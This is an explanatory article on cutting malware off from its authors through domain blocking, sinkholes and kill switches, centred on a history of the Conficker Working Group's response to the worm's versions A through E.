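# Sinkholes and kill switches: stopping malware whose authors are unknown

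## Domain names, sinkholes and kill switches: how malware can be cut off from its authors

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Much of it relies on new orders or code from its authors, which an infected computer collects by regularly contacting an address on the internet. Defenders can often break this connection by taking over the address, without knowing who the authors are. Security companies and domain operators did this on a large scale against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. In May 2017 a single researcher halted another worm, WannaCry, by registering a domain name contained in its code.

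A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from whoever controls the malware, and they fetch those orders from a command server. Attribution means establishing which person, group or state is responsible for an attack, which can take years and may never succeed. A culprit-agnostic defence works without attribution. It acts on the code and the services the code relies on, and is the same whoever wrote the code.

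### From a name to a command

Suppose a laptop in a dentist's office is infected with a program of this kind, which contains the domain name of its command server. Computers find one another by numbers, called Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those numbers. The laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by the office's internet provider. Unless the resolver has a recent answer stored, it asks the registry, which runs one top-level domain, such as .com or .cn. The registry's servers refer the resolver to a name server chosen by the domain's holder, and that server supplies the IP address. The laptop then connects to the machine at that address and asks for a file. As the Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) explains, the lookup comes before any request for a particular page or file, so a failed lookup ends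 the exchange before the command server has received anything. If the lookup succeeds, the malware follows the instructions in the server's reply, which may be to send spam or install another program.

Simple malware does not check who runs the server that answers it, so whoever controls the domain name decides what the infected computer receives. Every copy of the program needs that domain, and a third party, the registry, can take it away.

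Several organisations are involved in the steps just described. A registrar sells domain names to the public, and the buyer is the registrant. The registry keeps the master list of names in its top-level domain. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the domain name system. Its contracts bind registrars and the registries of generic domains such as .com, while the registries of country domains such as .cn follow their own policies. The command server typically runs on a hosting company's computer.

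A hosting company can shut down the command server, but the malware's author can rent another and point the same name at it. An internet provider can set its resolver to refuse the name or return a false address, which protects only the people who use that resolver. *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a briefing on such blocking, reports that about 21 percent of users worldwide rely on public resolvers instead. A registrar or registry can suspend the name, which stops it working for everyone. *Combatting DNS Abuse* (gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group, 2021), a guide by the registries of generic domains, recommends suspension in most cases and advises against deletion, because the malware's author can register a deleted name again. The registry can also redirect the name to a different server or transfer it to a new holder, though registries typically transfer names only under a court order.

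### Domain generation algorithms

A single domain name is easy to suspend, so malware authors adapted. Gabriel Andrews, co-chair of ICANN's Public Safety Working Group, which brings police concerns to ICANN, described how in *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), the transcript of an ICANN meeting. Early malware carried a fixed IP address. When police learned to seize it, authors switched to a domain name, which they could quickly point at a new machine. When police learned to seize the domain, authors gave their malware a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a fresh list of domain names each day. The author can register any of these names to reach the infected machines.

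In an invented example, much simpler than a real one, the malware writes the date as eight digits, so 9 March 2027 becomes 20270309. It turns each digit into a letter (0 becomes a, 1 becomes b, and so on up to j) and looks up the result under .com. It then moves every letter seven places along the alphabet and tries that name under .org, then moves the letters another seven places and tries the new name under .cn.

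| Date | Under .com | Under .org | Under .cn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2027 | cachadaj | jhjohkhq | qoqvorox |
| 10 March 2027 | cachadba | jhjohkih | qoqvorpo |

Every infected machine computes the same three domain names on the same day, without any message from the author. The author runs the same calculation, registers one of the names, such as the one under .org, and sets up a server there. Lookups of the other two fail, but the malware tries each name in turn until a server answers.

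The weakness is that every infected machine holds a copy of the rule. An analyst who takes the program apart (reverse engineering) can work out which names the malware will try the next day, or on any day of the following year. Defenders would lose this head start if the author fed the algorithm something that nobody knows in advance, such as the closing price of a share, but the author would then have to register names in a hurry too.

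Even defenders who know the list are at a disadvantage, because they must control every name on every day, while the author needs only one name on one day. Andrews stressed that a single failure lets the author send new instructions to all the machines and start again. Conficker's authors lengthened the list, which takes almost no effort, and also spread it over more top-level domains so that more registries had to cooperate.

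However, long lists also work against the malware's author by making the malware easier to notice. Verisign's *Industry Insights* (2021) describes a botnet whose machines were sending more than 27.5 billion lookups a day to Verisign, the registry for .com and .net. That was roughly a tenth of all the DNS traffic the company received. After coordinating with ICANN and other registries and registrars, Verisign registered the names that were still unregistered. Between December 2020 and mid-January 2021 it pointed 1,479 of them at its own servers, and the traffic fell by more than 25 billion lookups a day. Verisign needed the botnet's list of names to do this, but it did not need to identify a suspect.

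John Crain of ICANN said at the same meeting as Andrews that malware authors deliberately put names already in use on some lists, including those of critical services, and that some algorithms produce plausible words instead of gibberish. A registry that blocked every name on such a list could take an innocent site offline, so somebody has to check the names first. Malware that generates names from the date needs each one for only a day or two, but most registries had no system for blocking a name that briefly. According to Crain, they blocked whole lists by hand and left them blocked, and some now keep lists of hundreds of thousands of names that probably no longer matter.

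### Four ways to intervene

A sinkhole is a server to which defenders redirect malware's traffic, so that infected machines report to them instead of the author. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, described how he used sinkholes in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He looked for active botnets' command domains that were unregistered or had expired, pointed them at a sinkhole, and logged the IP addresses that connected so that others could warn the victims. He then searched the malware for flaws that might let the domain's new owner take over the botnet. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year. If the author already holds the domain, a registry can redirect it by changing its name servers. The sinkhole operator has to know which domain the malware contacts and what its requests look like, to tell infected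 machines from stray visitors. Defenders don't need to know who the author is, because infected machines connect to whichever server the domain points to.

Pre-registration means registering or blocking the domains malware will contact before its author can register them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's history of the response to the Conficker worm, reports that the security company FireEye tried this against the Srizbi botnet in November 2008 with some success. Defenders must reproduce the algorithm that generates the domain names exactly, because one wrong letter leaves the real name free. A registry that reserves a name refuses everyone who applies for it, so defenders do not need to identify the author.

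A registry can reserve a name easily and without ICANN's permission, but a reserved name doesn't point to any server, so defenders learn nothing about the machines that look it up. To find the victims, the registry has to create the name and point it at a sinkhole, which the contracts make harder. CENTR's *ICANN85* (2026) explains that a generic registry may register names only through an accredited registrar, and that each new name incurs a fee to ICANN, which adds up when a botnet uses tens of thousands. After Conficker, ICANN created a waiver for such emergencies, and Crain could not remember ever refusing one.

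Coordination is a harder problem than fees. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) found that police still had to contact each affected registry separately, because no central office passed the lists on. In June 2026, GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, still called for a central mechanism.

A kill switch is a condition in malware's code that makes the program stop, whether or not its author meant it for that purpose. The condition can be a date or the presence of a certain file. In WannaCry it was a reply from a domain that nobody had registered. Defenders have to know what the program tests for and what it does with the result, which they can learn by running a copy on an isolated machine, once with the condition met and once without. If they get this backwards, they might set off the damage they meant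 to prevent. Anyone who meets the condition can stop the program, so defenders again don't need to know who wrote it. But a kill switch works only on copies that contain it. The day after stopping WannaCry, Hutchins warned that its authors could delete the check and try again, and he urged everyone to patch their systems.

Defenders can go further and send a command that makes the malware delete itself. This requires the most detailed knowledge of the code, because the malware must have a deletion function or accept new programs, and defenders must reproduce the format of its commands, including any encryption. Malware authors can prevent this by requiring a digital signature, a mathematical proof that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Conficker accepted only signed code, and Piscitello presumed that only its authors had the key. Defenders who controlled Conficker's domains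 could therefore receive messages from infected machines but could not send them commands. Malware that does not check for a signature will carry out a correctly formatted command from any sender. The identity of the computer's owner then matters more than the author's, because a removal command alters somebody else's machine, and defenders have generally wanted a court's permission before sending one.

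### What a response can achieve

Cutting a botnet off from its command server prevents the author from issuing new orders, but the malware stays on the infected machines and continues whatever it was already doing. A worm keeps spreading, because it needs no orders to do so. To stop the spread, defenders need a kill switch, or they have to get owners to repair the flaw through which the worm enters. Remediation means repairing that flaw and removing the malware from machines that already have it. Deterrence, which means discouraging further attacks by the same author or by others, is a separate aim.

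In 2016 an international police operation took away the command domains of the Avalanche botnet, which criminals used for ransomware and bank fraud. More than 40 registries took part, and according to ICANN's issue report they seized, blocked or sinkholed about 800,000 names a year from 2016 to 2019. Police had to return to court each year for authority over the next year's list. The operation cut off the criminals' control, but in 2021 Verisign wrote that many of the machines were still infected and that the threat could grow again if registries stopped holding the names.

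Neither registries nor ICANN can clean an infected computer. A sinkhole logs IP addresses, so an internet provider has to match each address to a customer, who then has to act on the warning. Crain recalled that the domain industry had thought mainly about blocking communication, while police and security specialists cared more about reaching victims. The group that fought Conficker published removal tools but, in Piscitello's words, "could not enforce remediation".

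Defenders don't need to know who wrote malware to block its domain names, and knowing helps little with cleaning an infected machine. Attribution matters mainly for deterrence, since nobody can arrest or sue an unknown person. In February 2009, Microsoft announced both a partnership with domain operators against Conficker and a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of its authors. The partners blocked domains without waiting for anyone to claim the reward. Identifying an author may also lead police to the command servers or a signing key, which helps with control of the malware and perhaps with its removal. An author who remains free can write a new version, as Conficker's authors did after defenders blocked their first lists of domains.

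Trying to identify malware's author can conflict with trying to cut the author off from it. Dennis Tan, who represented the registries at the 2026 meeting, described a tactic in which the registry lets a criminal register one of the generated names, records traces of the purchase, such as an IP address, and then immediately disables the name. Reserving the name in advance would yield no such evidence. But if the registry is slow to disable the name, the infected machines may receive commands first.

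## Conficker A and B: registering the worm's domains before its author could

FireEye tried to hold the Srizbi botnet by registering its domains in advance, but the attempt failed within weeks because the company ran out of money for it. Srizbi consisted of more than 500,000 computers and sent up to 40 percent of the world's spam, according to iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns*. Its command servers were at McColo, a hosting company whose internet providers disconnected it in the second week of November 2008. A week later, FireEye had counted 450,000 IP addresses still trying to connect to the missing servers, as Dunn (2008) reported in *Srizbi botnet flounders after McColo shutdown*.

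Srizbi's authors had planned for infected machines losing contact with their command server. A machine that could not reach the server computed a few domain names and tried those, and the names changed every three days. Krebs (2009), in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, reports four names, and Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, reports five. FireEye worked out the algorithm and bought a couple of hundred names before the criminals could.

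FireEye stopped buying Srizbi's domain names after about two weeks. Fengmin Gong, its chief security content officer, told Keizer that the company could not afford to go on. A day later, on 25 November, unknown people registered the next set of names in Russia and pointed them at new servers, most of them in Estonia. The Register (2008) reported that about 100,000 infected machines were able to connect to those servers over some 13 hours. The servers gave the machines a new version of Srizbi that contained the Estonian servers' addresses, then ordered them to send spam. Buying names again would have done little about machines that had already updated.

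Gong said that registering the names was only meant to gain time to clean the machines. Sophos, another security company, found that Srizbi had still not recovered months later, partly because security companies kept interfering with its domains, so the defeat was perhaps smaller than it looked that week. But the criminals had needed only one set of unclaimed names, which they took four days after Conficker started to spread.

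### How the worm spread

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch, outside its monthly schedule, for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. An attacker could run any code on a computer, without a password, by sending this service a specially formed request. Hackers in China were already selling, for $37.80, a tool that did this, according to *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), a study by the research institute SRI International.

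Conficker A appeared on 21 November. An infected computer picked IP addresses at random and sent the same kind of request to each. If the machine at that address lacked the patch, the request made it connect back and download a copy of the worm, which then began picking addresses too. SRI monitors a block of addresses for such traffic. On 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing it, roughly the usual level from old malware. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour. These numbers come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based largely on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

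The patch closed this route completely, but the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Some organisations delayed patching because they feared disrupting working machines. Porras and colleagues give the example of a hospital in Sheffield where the worm got into the operating ward. They also found many infections in countries where pirated copies of Windows were common and patching was rare.

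Conficker B, released on 29 December, added two ways to spread. It tried more than 240 common passwords on other computers in the same network. It also copied itself to USB drives, along with a file that made Windows offer the option "Open folder to view files" when the drive was plugged in. Choosing that option ran the worm. The drives carried Conficker B to computers it would not otherwise have reached, including some in the US government. People also reinfected computers they had cleaned by plugging in the USB drives they had used to save their files.

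### 250 names a day

The worm had no fixed task beyond spreading. To receive one, each infected computer tried the domain names generated for that day and requested a file from any server that answered. Conficker A did this every three hours from 26 November 2008, and Conficker B did it every two hours from 1 January 2009.

Porras and colleagues reconstructed the domain name calculation from the worm's code. The worm scales the current date by fixed constants to produce a seed for a pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so every infected machine gets the same sequence on the same day. One number from the sequence sets the length of the name, from five to eleven letters. Each letter then comes from its own number between 0 (a) and 25 (z). A last number between 0 and 4 selects .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.

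On 12 February 2009, Microsoft (2009) published a list that included puxqy.net, one of Conficker A's domain names for that day. The worm subtracted three from eight to get a length of five, drew 15, 20, 23, 16 and 24 for the letters, and drew 1 for .net. It repeated this until it had 250 names. Conficker B used the same method with different constants and added .cn, .ws and .cc, the country domains of China, Samoa and the Cocos Islands. The two lists never overlapped, so defenders had to deal with 500 names a day.

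Each request also included a count of the machines that the sender had infected so far, which the security company F-Secure used to estimate the size of the outbreak. Porras and colleagues found that the counts were far too high, probably because the worm could reinfect machines and count them again. The counts from just seven countries added up to more than 27 million infections. SRI instead counted the addresses that contacted its own registered domains over three days, and estimated that about a million machines were actively running Conficker A and fewer than three million Conficker B.

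### Why nobody else could give orders

An infected computer did not run every file that a server sent it. The worm first checked for the author's digital signature, in a procedure that Porras and colleagues describe step by step. The author puts the new program through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a number of fixed length, M. Changing the file changes M. The author encrypts the program with M as the password, then raises M to a secret power d, divides by a very large number N and keeps the remainder:

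Sig = M^d mod N

This remainder is the signature, and the author sends it along with the encrypted program. Every copy of the worm contains N and a public power, e, with which it recovers M:

M = Sig^e mod N

The worm uses M to decrypt the program, computes the program's hash and compares the two. If they differ, it discards the file.

Suppose N is 33, the secret power 7 and the public power 3. If M is 4, the author computes 4^7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 16. The worm computes 16^3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4, the original M. An analyst can read 33 and 3 in the worm's code but not 7. To find 7, the analyst has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. That is easy for 33, but N was about 300 digits long in Conficker A and more than 1,200 in Conficker B, and nobody in 2009 could factor numbers of that size.

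Conficker's author had good reason to require a signature. Symantec pointed out that a stranger who works out the domain name algorithm and the message format can steal a botnet of this kind, and the author knew this. The signature kept out both rival criminals and defenders.

The signature check also limited the damage if defenders missed a domain, because only someone with the secret key could make real use of it. Some defenders still worried that another organisation or a state might find a way to hijack the worm.

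### From private purchases to a working group

In the first weeks nobody coordinated the response. Krebs reports that SRI's researchers infected machines in their laboratory and changed the clocks to see which domains the worm would look up on past and future dates. When they checked who owned the domains, they found that security researchers and antivirus companies had bought hundreds of them to count infected machines. One researcher told Krebs of registering several in the names of the FBI and Microsoft.

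Rick Wesson, who ran the security company Support Intelligence in San Francisco, began registering names in November. By January his company was buying 500 a day, as many as the two versions generated together, and paying for them itself. Microsoft's later account, which CircleID republished as *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, put the price of registering that many names commercially at thousands of dollars a day. On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the bills. Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom had begun to contribute, but Neustar, the registry for .biz, concluded that the arrangement could not last and depended too much on one person. FireEye had lost Srizbi in the same way, at a much higher daily price.

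Registries could avoid most of the cost by reserving the names themselves, but according to Krebs, the contracts for .com, .net and .org at the time barred them from doing so on their own initiative. In late January, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar to register or block the .biz names. Joffe then asked ICANN to waive its fees, arguing that the worm threatened the security of the domain name system. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed and later extended the waiver to every Conficker name. Most of the cooperating registrars also charged nothing.

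A conference on domain name system security happened to bring many of the people involved to Atlanta on 3 February. Piscitello lists among them ICANN's managers and lawyers, the FBI, Microsoft, Support Intelligence and the companies that ran the five generic domains (Verisign, Neustar and Afilias). The three registry companies volunteered to block the names. ICANN agreed to approach the country registries and to consider treating Conficker as an exception to its contracts, so that the generic registries could continue blocking the names until 1 April.

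The group announced itself on 12 February. The press called it the Conficker Cabal, but its members preferred Conficker Working Group. A mailing list that had started with nine people two weeks earlier now connected more than 30 organisations. By that day, the group had registered every domain name the worm would generate in the next ten days.

The waiver meant that nobody had to pay thousands of dollars a day to keep the names from the worm's author. Registries still received no payment for the staff time they spent on blocking, and some country registries later complained of the cost. Georgia Tech, which stored the group's data, took terabytes of storage from other security projects. Many members did the work on nights and weekends, alongside full-time jobs.

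### The daily routine

Once analysts had the algorithm, researchers easily computed each day's names and sent them to the registries, which learned to block or register them automatically. Members spent most of their effort confirming that each name was out of the author's reach before the day it came up, and investigating every name that already had an owner.

The group pointed the domains it registered at six sinkholes, run by different member organisations. In early February it decided to combine the data at Georgia Tech, which the companies regarded as neutral because it did not compete with any of them. The group needed rules for access because a list of infected computers also shows which computers are easy to break into. Some members also worried that companies would use the data to sell malware removal services. Georgia Tech controlled access, and some companies restricted how others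 could use the data they supplied. Internet providers used sinkhole data to find infected customers, though several researchers told The Rendon Group that the Conficker group could have done more with it.

Other measures covered gaps in the blocking. Kaspersky computed a year's worth of names, and OpenDNS, which runs public resolvers, pointed them all at the sinkholes for its own users. This protected those users even if the author registered a name before the group could act, as happened a few times. Microsoft published its list so that companies could block the names on their own networks.

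The country registries, which ICANN's contracts do not bind, were harder to enlist. The registry for .ws helped early and shared its data. The one for .cn had close ties to the Chinese government, and the group worked hard on its request. China's authorities answered soon after a local holiday and agreed to pre-register the names. They had an interest in agreeing because China had about 2.6 million of the 10.5 million IP addresses on which SRI had seen either version by March, more than any other country. Wesson told Krebs that the cooperation was remarkable at a time when American officials talked mostly about the cyber threat from China. The cooperation had limits, though. China ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to exchange data with the United States caused conflict within the group.

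The US government did little by comparison. It paid for SRI's research, and police agencies from several countries followed the mailing lists, but members complained that the government received information and shared none. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

It is hard to tell how much the blocking prevented. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed credited it with keeping the author from using the botnet for a serious attack. But infected machines had been looking up names since 26 November, and for the first two months only scattered buyers were blocking the author. Porras and colleagues had not confirmed that the author used the update mechanism at all in that time, and The Rendon Group thought the author had not tried very hard. Better evidence that the blocking worked comes from March 2009, when the group blocking the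 domains missed a few names and some machines promptly upgraded to a new version. Evidently the author was still trying to use the domains, and the blocking had been stopping the updates.

### Names that belonged to somebody else

A random string of five letters is sometimes a domain that someone already owns. Sophos checked the 7,750 names on one of the lists for March 2009 (250 for each day) and found that 3,889 were active. According to Softpedia's *Conficker to Hit Legit Websites*, 3,861 of those already pointed to the defenders' servers. The remaining 28 belonged to other people. Most were for sale, but Infopackets' *Conficker Time Bomb Targets Southwest Airlines, Others This March* also lists a music site and a women's network in China's Qinghai province.

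The best-known legitimate domain on Conficker's list was wnsux.com, which Sophos (2009) warned the worm would contact on Friday 13 March. It belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had apparently bought the name to keep critics from using it and redirected visitors to the airline's main site. TahawulTech reported two dangers for the owners of such names. Millions of infected machines might connect on the same day and overload the site, as a deliberate attack would. Network administrators might also block the name because it was on a published list of Conficker domains, which would cut off the site's real visitors.

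Sophos contacted the owners. Southwest's address was out of service by the following Monday, according to iTnews' *Conficker worm targets legitimate travel site*, and The Rendon Group records that the airline redirected it to one of the Working Group's sinkholes. The airline lost the use of a minor address for a while, but its main site did not receive the worm's traffic. The Working Group routinely warned the owners of such domains in advance and offered help with the expected traffic.

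Reserving a name that nobody owns deprives no one, except perhaps a future buyer. Wesson worried that a later worm might generate so many names that defenders would tie up some of commercial value. The group also had names already in use taken down, which is a more serious matter. Members researched each site on the list that had an owner, and if they could not verify that it was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it offline. They often found sites that were spreading unrelated malware or spam, and had those removed as well. Some analysts said that the authorities in China took over names that had owners without researching them first.

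The group sometimes shut down a legitimate site by mistake. A few owners complained, and the group discussed each case and returned the site within a short time. The Rendon Group calls the error rate surprisingly low but gives no number. Its account relies on interviews with members of the group it was assessing, who also reviewed the draft, and would miss any owner who never learned why their site had vanished.

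The Rendon Group also raises a more basic objection, that no regulator oversaw the members and the registries when they took domains down. It replies that the takedowns were essential to containing the botnet, but that does not show that the working group had the authority to order them. The argument is strongest for domains the worm's author might have held, because one of those was enough to update the worm. It is much weaker for sites that were only spreading other malware, since taking them down did nothing to contain Conficker.

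The need for speed supported the group's argument, because the worm generated new names every day and, as Piscitello notes, even one day's wait for a court order could hold up the response. Some registries still insisted on an order before they would act. The group could not compel them, since it had no formal powers over anyone, including its own members. An unnamed security expert told Piscitello that people allow some leeway the first time somebody breaks the rules, but would criticize a mistake far more the second time. The emergency waiver that ICANN created after Conficker resolved the issue between ICANN and the generic registries, but it gave the owner of a wrongly closed site no new way to appeal.

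### The search for the author

Microsoft announced its $250,000 reward on the same day as the Working Group. The reward got far more attention in the press, but the group hardly discussed it. Members told The Rendon Group that catching criminals was a job for the police, and some did not offer more help because they feared becoming part of a court case over how they had handled the evidence. Wesson, however, told Krebs that the effort would not be a success until Microsoft had paid the reward and the people responsible were in jail.

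Some clues suggested that Conficker's author was Ukrainian. Conficker A exited without infecting a computer if it used a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and it avoided IP addresses in Ukraine. Malware authors sometimes spare their own country to avoid the attention of its police. Porras and colleagues at SRI noted that the installer for Antivirus XP, a fake security product, contained a similar check. Conficker A also tried to download Antivirus XP from a fixed address, though somebody took that site down early on. Baka Software, the company behind the product, had a registered location in Kiev. But the researchers acknowledged that the worm's authors might have planted the connection to mislead investigators, and Conficker B contained neither the Ukrainian checks nor the download.

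A stronger clue came from the defenders' own domains. On 27 December 2008, two days before Conficker B was released, a server that SRI had set up to receive Conficker A's traffic logged two requests in Conficker B's format, one from Kiev and the other from Buenos Aires. Conficker A could not produce that format, and Conficker B would not contact any domain before 1 January. Porras and colleagues concluded that somebody who knew the new version had either typed the requests by hand or run a test program that combined parts of both versions. SRI saw the requests only because it had registered the domain, so here pre-registration helped the search for the author.

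Registering the domains could also complicate the criminal investigation. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs that the FBI was investigating people who had recently registered Conficker names. Researchers had registered hundreds of those names, some under false identities, so investigators had to separate the defenders' purchases from any the author had made.

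The blocking did not depend on finding the author. Researchers were buying domain names in November, before they had noticed the requests from Kiev, and the registries had agreed to help more than a week before Microsoft offered its reward. When The Rendon Group completed its history in June 2010, the defenders had blocked several million domains, and nobody had publicly identified the author.

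## Conficker C: 50,000 domains a day, peer-to-peer updates and machines never cleaned

Conficker's author changed the worm within four days of the Working Group's announcement. On 16 February 2009, SRI's researchers received a version that they called Conficker B++. They first took it for Conficker B in new packaging because it generated the same domain names. When they compared the code, Porras and colleagues found that the author had changed only 3 of Conficker B's 297 subroutines but had added about 39.

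The additions let the author update machines without using a domain name. Conficker closed the Windows flaw on the machines it infected, which kept rival malware out, but it still accepted requests that matched its own. In Conficker A and B, such a request could only install another copy of the worm. In B++, it could contain the web address of any program, which the infected machine would download and run if the author had signed it. B++ also opened a second entrance that accepted web addresses in the same way. The author now had to contact each machine instead of waiting for the machines to make contact. Porras and colleagues thought this might be a response to the blocking or just an attempt at faster updates.

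### Fifty thousand names

In early March a member of the Working Group noticed that a computer deliberately infected with Conficker B had installed something new. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, estimate that this version began to spread on the evening of 4 March, California time. From 1 April it would compute 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250. The names were spread over 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to countries. (The Rendon Group gives the number as 110 in some places and 116 in others.)

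Conficker C was also harder to remove. It disabled Windows' safe mode, deleted the restore points that let users return a machine to an earlier state, and blocked the websites of Microsoft and antivirus companies. It searched for security programs every second and shut them down. But it could not infect new computers, so its author could install it only on machines that already had an earlier version. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* (2009) describes it as more of an update than a new worm.

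Each machine running Conficker C picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random and tried them once a day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) suggests that the malware's author wanted to limit traffic, since three million machines contacting one server could knock it offline. The change also meant that if defenders missed a single name, the author could use it to reach only about 1% of the machines that day.

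A machine running Conficker A or B tried all 250 names on its list several times a day and contacted every one that worked. If the defenders missed one of Conficker B's names, every Conficker B machine online that day could fetch the author's program. A Conficker C machine had only 500 chances in 50,000, or 1 percent, of trying any particular name. If the author registered k names for one day, a machine would miss all of them with a probability of about 0.99^k. The share of machines reached is therefore:

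1 − 0.99^k

For 69 names, 0.99^69 is almost exactly one half. The formula also works for an author who registers one name a day for k days, because each machine makes a new random choice every day. After 30 days, the author has reached 26 percent of the machines. Symantec put the figure at a third within a month, but adding up 1 percent a day counts some machines twice.

| Names the author holds | Conficker A or B machines reached (names from that version's list) | Conficker C machines reached |
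|---|---|---|
| 1 name for one day | all that are online | 1% |
| 69 names for one day | all that are online | 50% |
| 1 name a day for 30 days | all that are online | 26% |
| 455 names for one day | not applicable (250 names in all) | 99% |

The last row shows how much harm one uncooperative registry could do. If the 50,000 names were spread evenly over 110 top-level domains, each would have about 455. By registering all 455 names in a single country's domain, the author could have reached 99 percent of the Conficker C machines in a day. An isolated mistake did much less harm than before, but the defenders now needed the cooperation of nearly every registry in the world.

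These are upper limits, because they assume every machine is online and each name works all day. Symantec pointed out that taking the author's server down within six hours would cut the number of machines reached that day to about a quarter.

### The missed domains

The author needed Conficker B's domains to install Conficker C, and the Working Group was supposed to hold all of them. It failed to register two, on 10 and 17 March, and more machines upgraded. Elsewhere in its history, the Rendon Group mentions three missed domains. Porras and colleagues suspected that the first upgrades, on 5 March, had also come through a domain. That could be the third.

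Most of the mistakes were human error, including some in generating the list of names. The volunteers were also building a much larger registration system and had little time to double-check the lists. On 19 March one of them wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c".

The upgrade to Conficker C reached only some of the infected machines. According to The Rendon Group, Conficker's author upgraded nearly a million computers, while SRI had estimated that there were almost three million active Conficker B machines. SRI knew of no Conficker A machine that had upgraded. Conficker A had its own list of domains, so a Conficker B domain that defenders missed could not be used to reach it.

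It is unclear why more Conficker B machines did not upgrade, since any of them could have found the missed domain names. The author's server may have been too slow for the traffic or online for only part of the day.

The group later automated its checks. As Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) explains, the group sent each registry a monthly list of names for the next several months, and software verified that each name was unavailable before the day Conficker would try it. Members still caught several unregistered names at the last moment and traced the lapse to a database error. By mid-2010 the group knew of no further lapse that had let machines upgrade.

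### Updates from one infected machine to another

Machines infected with Conficker C could pass programs directly to one another, peer-to-peer, so the malware's author no longer needed domain names to update them. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reconstructs how this worked, although the malware's author had scrambled the peer-to-peer code more thoroughly than any other part.

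A machine running Conficker C sent messages to addresses all over the internet until another Conficker C machine replied. The two compared the version numbers of their programs, and if one had a newer program, it sent the other a copy. The receiving machine checked the author's signature, using a different key from the one for programs downloaded through domains. If the signature was valid, the machine could run the program and offer it to every Conficker C machine it connected to afterwards.

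Peer-to-peer updates undid much of the protection in the 1 percent figure. Suppose the author reaches 1 percent of the machines through one domain, and each passes the program to one new machine an hour. The share of updated machines doubles every hour, reaching 64 percent after six hours. The real spread would slow down as updated machines more often contacted others that already had the update. Taking away the domain after the first hour would make no difference. The author could also start from a single infected machine and use no domain at all.

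Defenders had no central list of peers to take over, because the infected machines found one another by scanning. The signature check prevented anyone but Conficker's operators from sending a program through the network. Porras and colleagues noted that the protocol was very simple, which left few mistakes to exploit. They wrote in September 2009 that defenders had "no equivalent capability" against it.

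Researchers found that an infected machine used the 50,000 names only as a fallback. It looked them up if the peer-to-peer service failed to start or had no program to share. Once it had received a program from another machine, it stopped looking up names until that program expired. Some members of the Working Group concluded that the list was a decoy to exhaust the defenders. That may be too strong, since a program could also enter the network through a domain, but the domains the registries were guarding were the less important of the two routes.

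### Enlisting the registries

SRI published its first analysis of Conficker C by 8 March. Researchers knew the new domain names would come into use on 1 April because that date was written into the code. According to The Rendon Group, this gave defenders less than three weeks to organise registries in more than 100 countries.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response among all the country registries. Its staff used whatever contacts they had and asked the registries' regional associations for help. Piscitello reports that some of the official contact details were wrong or led to people who could not authorise a response. Some companies could act for several countries at once. Afilias, the company behind .info, also managed about a dozen country domains, including those of Honduras, Belize and India.

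Each registry received its own list of names and a briefing, known as the "go pack", on the threat and what the registry had to do. Some registries said they had to consult national rules first. One accused ICANN of threatening it, which The Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding.

The Working Group became hard to manage. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March the group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the malware, registering domains and running the sinkholes. About a dozen people made the main decisions.

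Accounts differ on how many registries joined. Microsoft wrote that all 110 were cooperating by 1 April. The Rendon Group says that the vast majority cooperated, but that a few considered the requested registrations illegal under their national rules. Piscitello recalls that the defenders doubted they could get every registry to act in time. Even one absent registry could have left the malware's author hundreds of names a day. The Rendon Group nevertheless reports that the defenders blocked every name for 1 April.

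### 1 April and Conficker E

The Working Group did not expect an attack on 1 April, although television and newspapers had presented it as the day the worm would strike. F-Secure had explained in advance that the date only marked the start of the new list of domains, and the author had little reason to act on a day when so many people were watching. That day, machines running Conficker C began looking up the new names and found no update.

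A week later, on 7 April, the author began using the peer-to-peer network to send a new program, Conficker E, to machines running Conficker C. It installed Waledac, which sends spam, and SpyProtect 2009, a fake antivirus product. Such products, known as scareware, warn of infections that don't exist and charge for removing them. Conficker E could also infect new computers through the original Windows flaw. It deleted itself on 3 May but left Conficker C in place.

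Researchers disagreed about who was behind Waledac. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro, quoted in Space War's *Conficker worm dabbling with mischief*, believed the same people had made Conficker and Waledac. The Rendon Group thought other criminals had made Waledac and that Conficker's author had given them access to the infected machines. The removal date of 3 May looks like the end of a rental but does not prove there was one.

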